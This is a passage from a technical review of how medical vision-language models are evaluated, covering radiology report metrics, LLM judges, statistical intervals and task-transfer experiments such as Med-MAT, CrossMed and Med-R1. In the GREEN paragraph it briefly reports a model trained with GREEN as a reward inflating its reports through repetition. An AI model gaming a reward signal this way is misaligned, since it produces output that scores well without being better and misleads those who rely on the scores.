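BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the share of the candidate's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short texts. If we count only single words, A matches on 8 of its 9 words and B on 5 of its 21, so A, the dangerous report, scores much higher. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested BLEU and similar measures by altering spine MRI reports in controlled ways. Some changes, such as swapping in synonyms, kept the meaning, while others reversed a negation or moved a finding to the wrong level of the spine. They concluded that such measures are a poor guide to clinical correctness and routinely fail to penalise a finding at the wrong level.

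RadGraph F1 compares the clinical content of two reports. A trained parser turns each report into a graph. The nodes are body parts and observations, marked as present, absent or uncertain, and the links show relations such as where an observation is located. The score is the F1 of the overlap between the two graphs. It detects a reversed negation but weights all mismatches similarly, so A would lose little for naming the wrong side. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *RadEval* that the measure can be no better than its parser and the parser's training data.

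GREEN uses a language model to compare the reports and count errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained this model on GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 report pairs. It looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't mention, and a missing comparison. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

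If the model counts correctly, A scores 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 and B scores 1. It sometimes miscounts, and Ostmeier and colleagues found that it deviated most from radiologists on location errors. GREEN can also be gamed. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when other researchers used GREEN as a training reward, their model's reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

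Radiologists can rate reports by counting errors or by giving an overall score. This is slow and expensive, and radiologists often disagree about which errors matter.

### How well these measures agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test a report measure by checking whether it puts reports in the same order as radiologists do. Kendall's tau is the share of report pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, with a correction for ties. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Corbière and colleagues compiled these values:

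| Measure | ReXVal: X-ray, all errors | RadEvalExpert: X-ray, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT: CT, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | Not given | 0.40 |

RadMatch is their own method. A language model lists the findings in each report, matches them and grades the differences.

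The first column makes the older measures look much better than they are for judging AI models. ReXVal's candidates are reports on other patients, which often differ from the reference in obvious ways. In RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the candidates, BLEU and RadGraph F1 have essentially no relation to the number of significant errors. GREEN's 0.18 means that it orders about 59% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. On CT, agreement among the radiologists themselves was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones.

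Even these figures partly reflect report length, because longer reports offer more opportunities for error. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the statements in both reports. On RadEvalExpert, this count had a tau of 0.261 with total errors, compared with 0.180 for GREEN. They also ran RadMatch with a different language model on 200 of the pairs and got 0.485 for significant errors, so RadMatch's lead over the older measures seems to be real. But when Corbière and colleagues compared only reports on the same scan, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON, another language-model measure, shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 on significant errors.

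Report writing also needs an equivalent of the chance level. Corbière and colleagues used the same report, describing a normal patient, for every scan. On MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays from ReXrank, a public leaderboard for report-writing models, this fixed report averaged 2.53 significant errors and the best of ten models averaged 2.08. On CT, 38 of 41 results were significantly worse than the fixed report's. If scores started from zero, those models would get credit despite doing worse than a report written without looking at the scan.

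### Marking open answers with a second model

Short open answers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *PeFoMed* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored one model's answers to the open questions in VQA-RAD in three ways. Exact matching gave 62.6%, GPT-4 gave 79.9%, and ten human raters (four clinical staff and six medical students) gave 77.7%. Exact matching rejected answers such as "chest x-ray" where the reference said "x-ray". Evaluators therefore increasingly use a language model as a judge.

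The judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, but not the image, as in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025). The judge's prompt in that paper includes an example in which "right frontal lobe" counts as correct when the reference is "right", although nothing in the reference confirms the lobe. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), the judge also receives the image. This could help it score a reply that is more precise than the reference, but the score then depends on how well the judge reads medical images.

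Negation can reverse a diagnosis by changing only one word, but good judges usually detect it. Huang and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for typed answers, on sentences with planted errors. Jev ranked a sentence with a false negation as less supported than an unaltered one about 98% of the time.

Side is harder to judge because a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's left on the viewer's right. "On the right of the image" and "left lung" can describe the same place, and a judge that receives only text may mark the reply wrong. Severity has no sharp boundaries, so the judge must decide whether "small" and "moderate" differ enough to matter. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) compared error counts from LLM judges and radiologists. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing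 findings, but 0.26 to 0.47 for rarer types, including wrong location and severity. When they planted several omissions in one report, the LLM judges undercounted them. RadMatch partly addresses these problems by comparing side and presence with fixed rules and leaving only the rest to the judge.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 400 report pairs from the benchmark *ReEvalMed* (2025), half with a clinically significant error and half with only harmless differences. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the significant errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 91.5% of the errors and accepted 84.0% of the harmless differences. When Claude had to find the differences in one step and grade them in another, its acceptance of harmless differences fell to 51.0%.

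A judge's bias can also differ between tasks, which is a particular danger in studies of transfer. On Liu and colleagues' short answers, GPT-4 was within about two points of the human raters, but on reports it gave an average mark of 3.08 out of 4 where humans gave 2.24. Comparing the two tasks using GPT-4's marks would have overestimated how well the tested model's skill at answering questions carried over to reports. GPT-4's report marks barely changed between runs, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate.

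### Checking the judge against clinicians

*GRASP* (2026) has the best check of a judge among the recent studies. Two physicians compared 200 replies with their reference answers, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had replied. They agreed with each other on 179 replies (89.5%), and the judge agreed with them on 168 of those (93.9%). In ten of the 11 mismatches, the judge rejected a reply that both physicians accepted, so it was slightly too strict. The 93.9% excludes the replies on which the physicians disagreed, which were probably the hardest. *Adapt or Calibrate?* reports 96.5% agreement between its judge and a human on 200 free-form replies, but the human was one of its authors and not a clinician, so this is weaker evidence on clinical distinctions.

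Studies often add Cohen's kappa, the chance-adjusted score from above with agreement in place of accuracy. Suppose a judge and a clinician agree on 90% of replies. If each marks half the replies as wrong, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 90% as wrong, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a similar drop in kappa on PathVQA, where the tested models made more mistakes, though longer answers may also have contributed. It is better to report kappa alongside how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a reply.

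The sample used to check the judge should include near misses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge whose kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on altered ones. In a reasonable check, at least two clinicians would mark a few hundred replies blind. The replies would cover all tasks and models, with extra cases of errors in side, negation or severity. The evaluator should then keep the judge and its settings fixed. Even more reasoning can make a judge worse. Bologna and colleagues found that Claude Opus's correlation with experts fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort.

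### Combining the tasks

Once each task has a sound score, the evaluator has to decide how to report them together. In this made-up example, assume that the scores are already on comparable scales:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Report writing | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Plain mean | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.25 |
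| Worst task | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The models tie on the plain mean, although B can't locate anything. The mean lets gains on other tasks fully offset the 0.50 lost on detection, which may be wrong for a hospital that needs all four tasks. A mean over questions can be even worse, because it weights each task by its number of questions. In OmniMedVQA, 2% of the questions are about severity, so a model could fail all of them and lose only two percentage points.

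Mean rank avoids the problem of unlike scales but leaves out the size of the differences. Here B has the better mean rank, because a total failure counts no more against a model than a narrow second place. Adding a third model can also change the mean ranks. The worst-task score shows B's failure, but it leaves out the other tasks and is sensitive to noise.

Only the full set of task scores is fully adequate for studying transfer, because the aim is to see which skills rose or fell together. If readers need a single number, the unweighted mean, reported alongside the lowest task score, is probably the least misleading choice.

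### How uncertain a score is

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on which cases happened to be in the test. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeated cases, and recomputes the score. The evaluator does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

What the evaluator draws should be patients, along with all their images and questions. As in VQA-RAD, several questions about one scan carry less information than the same number about different patients. If each patient has *m* questions and the correlation between results for the same patient is ρ, then *n* questions are worth about

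$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 400 questions about 40 patients, with ρ = 0.3. They are worth about 108 questions. At 60% accuracy, the 95% interval is 9 points either way, while resampling by question would suggest 5.

To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same resampled patients for both and compute an interval for the difference. Huang and colleagues did this, resampling by study. On 100 report pairs, their measure had a tau of 0.573 with radiologists, compared with 0.448 for GREEN. The interval for the difference ran from −0.006 to 0.256, which includes zero, so their measure was not clearly better.

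Large benchmarks often include tasks with too few items to score reliably. With 20 independent items and 60% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 21 points either way. If a model gets all 20 wrong, every bootstrap resample is also all wrong, so the bootstrap interval has zero width even though the true accuracy could be around 15%. Small samples distort worst-task scores the most. If a model's true accuracy is 60% on each of ten 20-item tasks, its lowest observed score will average about 43%.

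None of these intervals includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Data from thousands of patients can give precise scores on four tasks and still leave the model's performance on a fifth very uncertain.

### Why two papers report different scores

Two carefully done papers can report different scores for the same model on the same dataset because they used different cases or different versions of the same measure. Liu and colleagues, for example, used only SLAKE's English questions. CheXpert Plus, a chest X-ray collection, has no official test set, so *RadEval* uses its public validation set. Xu and colleagues also warn in *RadEval* that variants of RadGraph F1 differ in what they count as a match.

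Prompts affect scores by shaping the form of the reply. Liu and colleagues told their model to give a short answer. Without that instruction, the model could answer correctly in a full sentence and fail an exact match. Different rules for extracting and marking the answer can change a score just as much, as the gap between 62.6% and 79.9% on VQA-RAD shows.

The scoring rule can reverse a conclusion about transfer. Liu and colleagues trained a general model to write captions for medical images, then tested it on SLAKE's open questions before any training on question answering. By exact match, caption training cut the model's score from 23.9% to 11.6%, which they describe as negative transfer. When GPT-4 marked the answers, the score rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. Caption training had probably made the model wordier but no less able to answer. On PathVQA, the overall score fell under both rules,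 so the harm there was probably real. Evaluators who keep the raw replies can rescore them under a second rule to see whether a drop in score depends on the rule.

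## Testing transfer by withholding tasks from training

Benchmark scores like those on MMBU cannot show where a model's skill came from. To measure directly whether learning one task helps with another, an experimenter has to train models with and without the first task, leave the second task out of training for all of them, and test them on the second. Training every model in the comparison is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

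### The basic experiment

Suppose the question is whether learning to name conditions on chest X-rays helps a model to grade their severity. The experimenter keeps all grading questions out of the training data, then tests four versions of one base model on them:

- The base model as it is.
- A version trained on unrelated medical data, such as questions about skin photographs.
- A version trained on the same number of related samples, here questions that ask for the condition on a chest X-ray.
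- A version trained on the grading questions themselves, which shows what score is within reach.

The unrelated version is needed because almost any training on multiple-choice questions teaches a model how to answer them. A case from Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, the revised version of their study, shows how much this matters. Their target was the detection of bleeding on brain CT scans. The base model scored 33%, and a version trained on brain X-rays and lung CT scans scored 60%, which looks like a gain of 27 points. But a version trained on unrelated images scored 50%. The better estimate of transfer is therefore

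$$\text{accuracy after related training} - \text{accuracy after unrelated training} = 60 - 50 = 10 \text{ points}$$

The number of training samples also has to match across the runs being compared, since a model that trains for longer may improve at answering questions in general. The base model should have been trained on little medical material before the experiment, because that training may already have covered the "withheld" task.

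### Recombining known elements: Med-MAT

Cai and colleagues tested compositional generalisation, the ability to handle a new combination of familiar elements, as in the brain X-ray experiments described earlier. They merged their 106 datasets into 53 subsets, each with its own combination of modality, body area and task, and called the collection Med-MAT. They capped each training subset at 3,000 samples, gave every label equal weight in the tests, and wrote questions with up to four options. Their main base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model whose training record is public and includes very little medical data.

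A pilot study compared training a model on each of 25 subsets separately with training it on all 25 together. Joint training was more accurate on every subset. Average accuracy was 30% for the base model, 53% after training on only the subset being tested, and 80% after joint training. On 12 other subsets held out of training, the jointly trained model was more accurate than the base model on 11, and average accuracy rose from 31% to 45%.

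The 27-point advantage of joint training is poor evidence of transfer, because the joint model had about 25 times as much training data. The single-subset models also seem to have trained too little. On kidney CT scans, training on 3,000 samples from the target subset raised accuracy only from 22% to 24%, while joint training reached 96%. For COVID on lung CT, training on the target subset gave 49%, but training only on related subsets gave up to 81% in a later experiment. Related data can hardly be more informative than the target's own data, so training on one small subset probably gave the model too few steps to learn the task.

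The main experiment is much better controlled. For each target, Cai and colleagues chose two related subsets that together supply the target's elements, and an equal amount of data from subsets that share no element with it. These are six of the 43 results, in percent:

| Related training data | Withheld target | Base model | Unrelated training | Related training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain CT, bone X-rays | Brain X-rays | 49 | 49 | 91 |
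| Cancer on CT, COVID on X-ray | COVID on CT | 47 | 46 | 72 |
| Skin diseases, mouth cancer | Skin cancer | 40 | 33 | 63 |
| Severity in bones, breast diseases | Bone diseases | 37 | 33 | 39 |
| Cell types, severity in eye photographs | Severity in cells | 23 | 33 | 32 |
| Lung CT, bone X-rays | Lung X-rays | 30 | 32 | 28 |

Cai and colleagues mark 37 of the 43 experiments as successes. In all 37, related training beat both the base model and the unrelated control, but the researchers set no minimum margin. Five of the successes beat the better of those baselines by only two points, and one beat it by a single point. The median gain across all 43 experiments is 6 points, and the 15 gains of 10 points or more are hard to dismiss.

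The small gains may be due to chance. Exact percentages from some repeat runs suggest that the bone-disease test had only about 134 questions, so the rise from 37% to 39% amounts to two or three more correct answers. Six of the 37 successes use that test. Cai and colleagues trained eight of the combinations three times each, and the scores varied little (the standard deviation was under 2 points). These repeats measure chance variation from training, but not from which questions the test happened to contain.

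The gains also depended on what was new about the target. The median gain over the better control was about 10 points in the 12 experiments where the label family stayed the same and only the pairing of modality and body area was new. It was between 3 and 4 points in the 14 where the modality stayed the same and the pairing of body area and label family was new. Labels apparently transferred better to new kinds of images than from one part of the body to another.

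None of the 43 experiments withholds a task completely. Compositional generalisation requires every element of the target to appear somewhere in training, so a model tested on bone diseases had always been trained on disease labels for another part of the body. "Task" in Med-MAT mostly means a family of labels, so even a fully withheld task would usually have been a new set of labels in the same multiple-choice format.

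One of Cai and colleagues' larger experiments comes closer. The targets were COVID on lung CT and COVID or pneumonia on lung X-rays. They fixed the training data at 15,000 samples and removed the subsets that shared the target's modality, area or task, one element at a time. Each removal lowered accuracy significantly compared with training on all related subsets. Training only on unrelated subsets left accuracy close to its starting level, even with 15,000 samples. However, the model still generalised somewhat after each removal, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that recombining elements can't be the only mechanism.

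The 43 experiments also don't include a model trained on only one of the two related subsets, which is a control needed to test for recombination. When the target was skin cancer, the model reached 63% whether the second subset was mouth cancer or cancer cells under the microscope. The skin-disease subset was the same in both cases, and training on it alone may have been enough to reach that score. It included collections labelled for melanoma, and the target task was telling malignant from benign melanoma images, so the experiment is closer to a test on a new dataset than to a test of recombination.

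The most impressive result, 91% on brain X-rays, also needs checking. The test images come from a public brain tumour collection, but doctors rarely use plain X-rays to look for brain tumours. If the collection contains MRI or CT slices instead, the model was tested on images much like the brain CT scans it had trained on.

Cai and colleagues attribute most of the failures to targets that need fine distinctions, such as telling COVID from other pneumonia, or grading severity on a scale that differs from the one in the training data. Some skill may still have carried over that a test without target examples missed. In the lung X-ray experiment, where accuracy fell from 30% to 28%, they added three example images per label to the prompt. The trained model then reached 37%, while the base model scored 29%. In four other combinations that had failed, the model learned the target faster from a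 few target samples if its training also included related data.

### Other base models, and transfer from detection

To see whether the effect was specific to LLaVA, Cai and colleagues repeated eight of the combinations with other models. They chose from combinations that had worked for LLaVA and compared only with the untrained model, so these averages, calculated from their tables, are probably too generous:

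| Model | Average gain over the untrained model, in points | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.0 | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 8.1 | 7 of 8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model | 17.7 | 8 of 8 |

The two newer general models gained less than LLaVA, and much of Llama's average gain came from one target, where it rose from 10%, far below chance, to 32%. That rise looks more like the model learning to answer in the right form than transferring medical skill.

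Cai and colleagues also tested whether detection data helps with classification, using two models that can draw boxes, NExT-Chat and MiniGPT-v2. Each experiment combined a detection subset with a classification subset and tested classification on a withheld target. Accuracy rose in all 16 experiments, by 1 to 13 points, with an average of about 5. They conclude that models can combine knowledge from detection and classification.

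This is suggestive at best, because these comparisons lack an unrelated control, and in 14 of the 16 experiments the classification subset already supplied the target's label family. The other two experiments, which took it from detection data, gained 3 and 2 points. In the opposite direction, NExT-Chat gained 7.5 and 5.4 points of overlap on two segmentation targets after training on related combinations.

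### CrossMed and its contradictions

CrossMed, which Singh and colleagues published in November 2025, looks better suited to the question because it treats classification and segmentation as different tasks. It has 20,200 questions from four public datasets, in five combinations:

- Chest X-rays, classification
- Chest X-rays, segmentation
- Brain MRI, classification
- Brain MRI, segmentation
- Lung CT, classification

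Training data counts as related if it shares two of the three elements with the target, and as unrelated if it shares at most one. A stricter "zero-overlap" condition allows no shared element. In the other conditions, Singh and colleagues withhold one named element. They trained LLaVA-Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on up to 4,500 examples per combination and averaged the two models' scores:

| Training data | Classification accuracy | Segmentation IoU |
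|---|---|---|
| All combinations, including the target | 84.3% | 0.75 |
| Related | 83.2% | 0.75 |
| Without the target's modality | 62.0% | 0.54 |
| Zero overlap | 58.1% | 0.49 |
| Without the target's body area | 58.0% | 0.49 |
| Unrelated | 48.7% | 0.32 |
| Without the target's task | 48.0% | 0.37 |

Singh and colleagues interpret the gap between 83.2% and 48.7% as strong evidence of compositional generalisation. Performance drops most when the task is withheld, which would mean that skill carries over more easily to new images than to a new form of answer. This finding would be important if the conditions matched the paper's description, but several of the numbers conflict with the definitions.

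The results conflict most clearly for segmentation. With only five combinations, a segmentation target has exactly one related training set, which is classification of the same kind of image. Training "without the task" should use that same set, since it removes segmentation but keeps the modality and body area. Yet the score is 0.75 for the related set and 0.37 for training "without the task". A separate experiment on transfer between tasks also trains on classification and tests segmentation, with scores of 0.67 for chest X-rays and 0.70 for brain MRI. These can't all be results of the same experiment, so at least some of the training sets must have differed from their descriptions.

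That separate experiment also tests the opposite direction, from segmentation to classification. The score rises from 0.41 to 0.74 on chest X-rays and from 0.38 to 0.72 on brain MRI. Singh and colleagues report these scores as IoU, which has no obvious meaning when the answer is a label.

The zero-overlap result is a problem for the argument that shared elements are what helps transfer. If they were, training on data that shares none of them should work no better than training on data that may share one. It worked better by 9 points in classification and by 0.17 in segmentation, far more than the reported variation of about 2 points and 0.01. Singh and colleagues present the 58.1% as a sign of robust reasoning and don't discuss why it is higher than the unrelated score.

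Lung CT shares only the task with the other two classification sets and nothing with the segmentation sets, so by the paper's definition it has no related training data. Yet the paper reports a related score for it, 72.0% in one table and 80.1% in another. Singh and colleagues may have counted lung and chest as the same body area, which would explain why there is a related score but not why it differs between the tables.

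The high scores after training on related tasks also depend on easy answer options. With random labels as distractors, accuracy was 83.2%. It fell to 66.3% when the distractors matched the target's body area, to 60.1% when they matched its modality and to 41.0% when they matched all three elements. One sample question asks whether an X-ray indicates pneumonia and offers "yes", "no", "cardiomegaly" and "pleural effusion". Only "yes" and "no" fit the question, so a model that understands English but can't read X-rays would get about 50% by guessing between them, roughly the overall score after training on unrelated tasks.

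In CrossMed's segmentation questions, the model chooses one of four masks, and the wrong masks don't overlap the right one. Each choice therefore scores 1 or 0, and an IoU of 0.75 means the model chose correctly about three times in four. Guessing would give about 0.25, so the score of 0.32 in the unrelated condition is close to chance. Singh and colleagues compare the 0.75 with 0.68 for a U-Net-style decoder and take the small difference as support for their format. But the decoder has to draw the mask itself, which is far harder than choosing one.

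### Why the theorem does not cover an unseen task

Singh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let $\hat{R}$ be the model's average error on $n$ training samples that share two elements with the target. Let $R$ be its true error over all combinations, $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of different models that training could produce, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the bound fails. They state that, with probability $1-\delta$,

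$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}{n}}$$

The square root shrinks as $n$ grows, so with enough related samples, a low training error would guarantee a low error everywhere, including on the withheld combination.

Bounds of this form are standard, but they require the training samples to come from the same distribution as the cases on which $R$ is measured. Here the samples come from only one part of that distribution. For example, a model trained only on classification might classify every image correctly but always pick the wrong segmentation mask. Its $\hat{R}$ would be 0, but if half of all cases are segmentation, its $R$ would be 0.5, and adding more classification samples would not change that.

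Singh and colleagues assume that modality, body area and task occur independently of each other. That assumption is about how often the elements appear together, so it doesn't show that doing one task well makes a model good at another. It is also false for CrossMed, where every MRI scan shows a brain.

### Measuring every pair of tasks: Med-R1

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld whole question types from training. They used the open-access part of OmniMedVQA, which has 88,996 questions of five types, and trained a small general model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on one type at a time. They then tested each trained model on all five types. The result is a transfer matrix, a table with one row per training type and one column per test type.

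The main training method was reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the reference answer. Here, the model instead writes four answers to each question, and a program gives each answer one point for the correct option letter and one for using the required format. Training then makes answers with above-average scores for that question more likely and the others less likely.

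The accuracies are easier to interpret as gains. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $a_{0j}$ is the zero-shot accuracy of the base model on task $j$, the gain is

$$g_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_{0j}$$

The first row below gives the base model's accuracy in percent, and the other rows give gains in points. Gains on the trained task are in brackets.

| Trained on | Anatomy | Disease | Severity grading | Modality | Other attributes |
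|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 30.7 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.9 | 42.2 |
| Anatomy | (65.4) | 22.5 | 11.9 | 38.7 | 32.7 |
| Disease | 23.5 | (61.7) | 30.3 | 38.0 | 41.9 |
| Severity grading | 21.6 | 21.2 | (42.7) | 37.4 | 32.1 |
| Modality | 24.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | (39.6) | 28.7 |
| Other attributes | 25.9 | 23.4 | 13.3 | 38.0 | (54.4) |

Scores on withheld tasks improved in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 27 points. Lai and colleagues report 32 points because their average includes the tasks each model trained on. Including those tasks also affects one of their main claims, that their model generalises across question types better than Qwen2-VL-72B, which is 36 times its size, by 74.6% to 72.6%. On withheld tasks alone, their model averages 69.5%, which is below the larger model's score.

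Most of the 27-point gain probably isn't transfer of medical skill, because the gains within a column are very similar whatever the model trained on. Questions about modality, for example, improved by 37 to 39 points after training on anatomy, disease, grading or other attributes. If the smallest withheld gain in each column is the gain that any training provides, that shared gain averages almost 24 of the 27 points.

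Lai and colleagues had no version trained on unrelated data, so the gains shared across tasks could come largely from learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly. The base model's scores fit this explanation. It scored only 30.7% on anatomy, close to chance, and a model that starts there can gain a lot just by answering in the right format. The images were also not very new, because the five question types draw on the same collection of datasets.

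Training on disease questions raised severity grading scores by 30 points, compared with 12 or 13 for the other sources. Lai and colleagues suggest that diagnosis teaches features that are useful for other tasks. However, they did not equalise the amount of data, and there are 55,387 disease questions but only 2,098 on grading. The advantage also disappeared in a second set of runs, where the model answered without writing out any reasoning. It then scored 63.8% on grading after disease training and 64.2% after anatomy training.

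Those runs again show why the average should exclude the trained task. Lai and colleagues report averages of 75.2% without reasoning and 74.6% with it, but both versions score 69.5% on the withheld tasks alone.

Reinforcement learning averages 74.6%, compared with 63.4% for supervised fine-tuning, and scores higher on all five question types. Again, these averages include the trained tasks, and Lai and colleagues don't give a full matrix for the supervised models. If the supervised models were as good as the reinforcement learning models on the tasks they trained on, they would average about 55% on withheld tasks, 14 points lower. If they were worse on their trained tasks, the gap in transfer would be smaller. Reinforcement learning probably did help with withheld question types here, but by an uncertain amount.

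### Later experiments and larger models

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning transfers so widely. They used 7-billion-parameter models and MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images with 12 classification tasks. They trained a model on one task, such as naming organs on CT slices, then tested it on that task, on the same organs in slices from other angles, on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and on other modalities.

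Accuracy improved on the trained task and often on the other slice angles, but it improved less on pneumonia and hardly changed on other modalities. This held whether training started from the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B or from OctoMed, a version of it with supervised medical training, although starting from the general model had more side effects.

Their explanation relies on Pass@16, the share of questions for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce occasionally, and does little where it could produce none. The accuracy results support this, but Pass@16 is a weak measure of what a model can produce on multiple-choice questions, because with eight options, 16 independent random guesses include the right one 88% of the time.

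Jeddi and colleagues also tested the published Med-R1 model on six other question sets. It averaged 52.6%, compared with 56.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without medical training. On the OmniMedVQA question types, Lai and colleagues had found Med-R1 about ten points ahead of the same model. Med-R1 is much smaller, so a lower score is unsurprising, but the reversal suggests that a good part of its advantage was specific to OmniMedVQA.

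Transfer can fail even when the task stays the same. *ReVision3D* (2026) describes a model trained to find liver lesions on CT scans. That model found only 16% of the lesions in the kidneys of 30 patients, while a model trained the same way on kidney data found 58%. The intervals (3% to 30% and 41% to 77%) are wide because there were so few patients, but they don't overlap.

Evidence from larger models is scarce. *RSIMed* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model trained on rare-disease diagnosis and tested on 525 tasks in consultation, clinical writing and research. Its score rose from about 0.36 to 0.376, or from about 0.29 to 0.303 after adjusting for answer length. These tasks are much less familiar to the model than another set of multiple-choice questions would be, and the gain is correspondingly small. With 525 tasks, the adjusted gain of 1.3 points may well be noise. The tasks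 also test clinical language more than image reading, so whether large vision-language models transfer better between image tasks than the small ones remains largely open.

All these experiments depend on someone deciding in advance which tasks are related, and counting shared labels is a crude way to do it. In *MedProb*'s probe experiments, training on the broad OmniMedVQA collection gave 72% on the radiology set SLAKE, only three points less than training on another radiology set, although most of OmniMedVQA's modalities have nothing to do with radiology. *Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships* (2026) tries to learn the relations from data instead. It covers 30 image tasks, including segmentation, removing noise and filling in missing parts, and trains a model to represent each task by examples of its inputs and outputs. Tasks with similar representations would be natural candidates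 for transfer, but an experimenter would still have to withhold one from training to find out whether the other helps.

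## Comparing medically adapted models with their base models

Outside researchers can rarely withhold a task from a large medical model's training, because the developer controls it. But they can often download the model and the general model it was adapted from, and give both the same test. Some who do this report gains of 15 points or more from medical adaptation and others report almost none, sometimes for the same pair of models.

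### The paired design

A paired comparison tests a medically adapted model against the base model whose weights it started from. The two models have the same architecture and size, and ideally differ only in the medical adaptation. The effect of adaptation on a task is then the adapted model's score minus the base model's score.

To measure transfer, testers need tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the medical training data. Suppose a developer adapts a model on chest X-rays and their reports. Naming conditions on other X-rays from the same hospitals closely matches the training data. Doing so on X-rays from a new hospital is a somewhat less similar task, and grading eye disease or drawing boxes around fractures is very different. If the adapted model gains 15 points over its base model on the closest task and nothing on the very different ones, its new skill hasn't carried over.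 If it gains 15 points on all of them, either the skill carried over or adaptation improved something more general, such as following the answer format.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, on 400 questions about different patients, the base model scores 58% and the adapted model 64%. If the tester treats the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 points. If the tester instead compares the models question by question and finds that only the adapted model was right on 60 questions and only the base model on 36, the interval narrows to about 1 to 11 points, which excludes zero.

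This comparison controls for everything the two models share, including the base model's training, but it can't show what that training contained. If the base model had already learned from medical articles, the gain from adaptation will understate how much a model can learn from medical data. And if the developer of the adapted model doesn't disclose the medical data used to adapt it, the tester can't be sure which tasks are very different from that data.

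Medical adaptation can also make a model more willing to answer or better at choosing a letter on multiple-choice questions. Separating these effects from gains in medical skill would require a control model, trained from the same base on unrelated data, which published pairs lack. Comparing an adapted model with its base therefore measures the total effect of one developer's adaptation. To learn much about transfer, researchers need to compare how scores change on tasks similar to the training tasks and on tasks unlike them.

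### Separate prompts and statistical ties

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve medical models with their base models. Ten handle only text. The two that also accept images are LLaVA-Med-7B, made from an early version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo-9B, made from Open-Flamingo. The medical training data for both came from journal articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and Med-Flamingo's also came from textbooks.

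Developers often choose a prompt that suits their own model and then use it for the base model too. Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried 11 prompt formats, which differed in details such as the headings and the punctuation around the option letters. For prompts with three worked examples, they tried each format with ten sets of examples, for 110 combinations. They then tested each model with the combination that had scored best for it on a separate set of questions.

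They then computed a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between the two models. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if the whole interval was below zero, and tied otherwise.

Jeong and colleagues compared two medical image models with their base models on eight sets of closed questions, making 16 comparisons. The medical models won one, tied 12 and lost three without worked examples, and won one, tied 13 and lost two with three examples. But when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the medical models won ten of the 16 without examples. The models and questions were the same, so most of the apparent benefit came from the method of comparison.

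Clinical-Camel, a medical text model with 70 billion parameters, never beat its base model on tests of medical knowledge when each model used the prompt and examples chosen for it. When both used the ones chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won 55% of the comparisons. On one test, apart from the worked examples, the two prompts differed mainly in how their headings were formatted.

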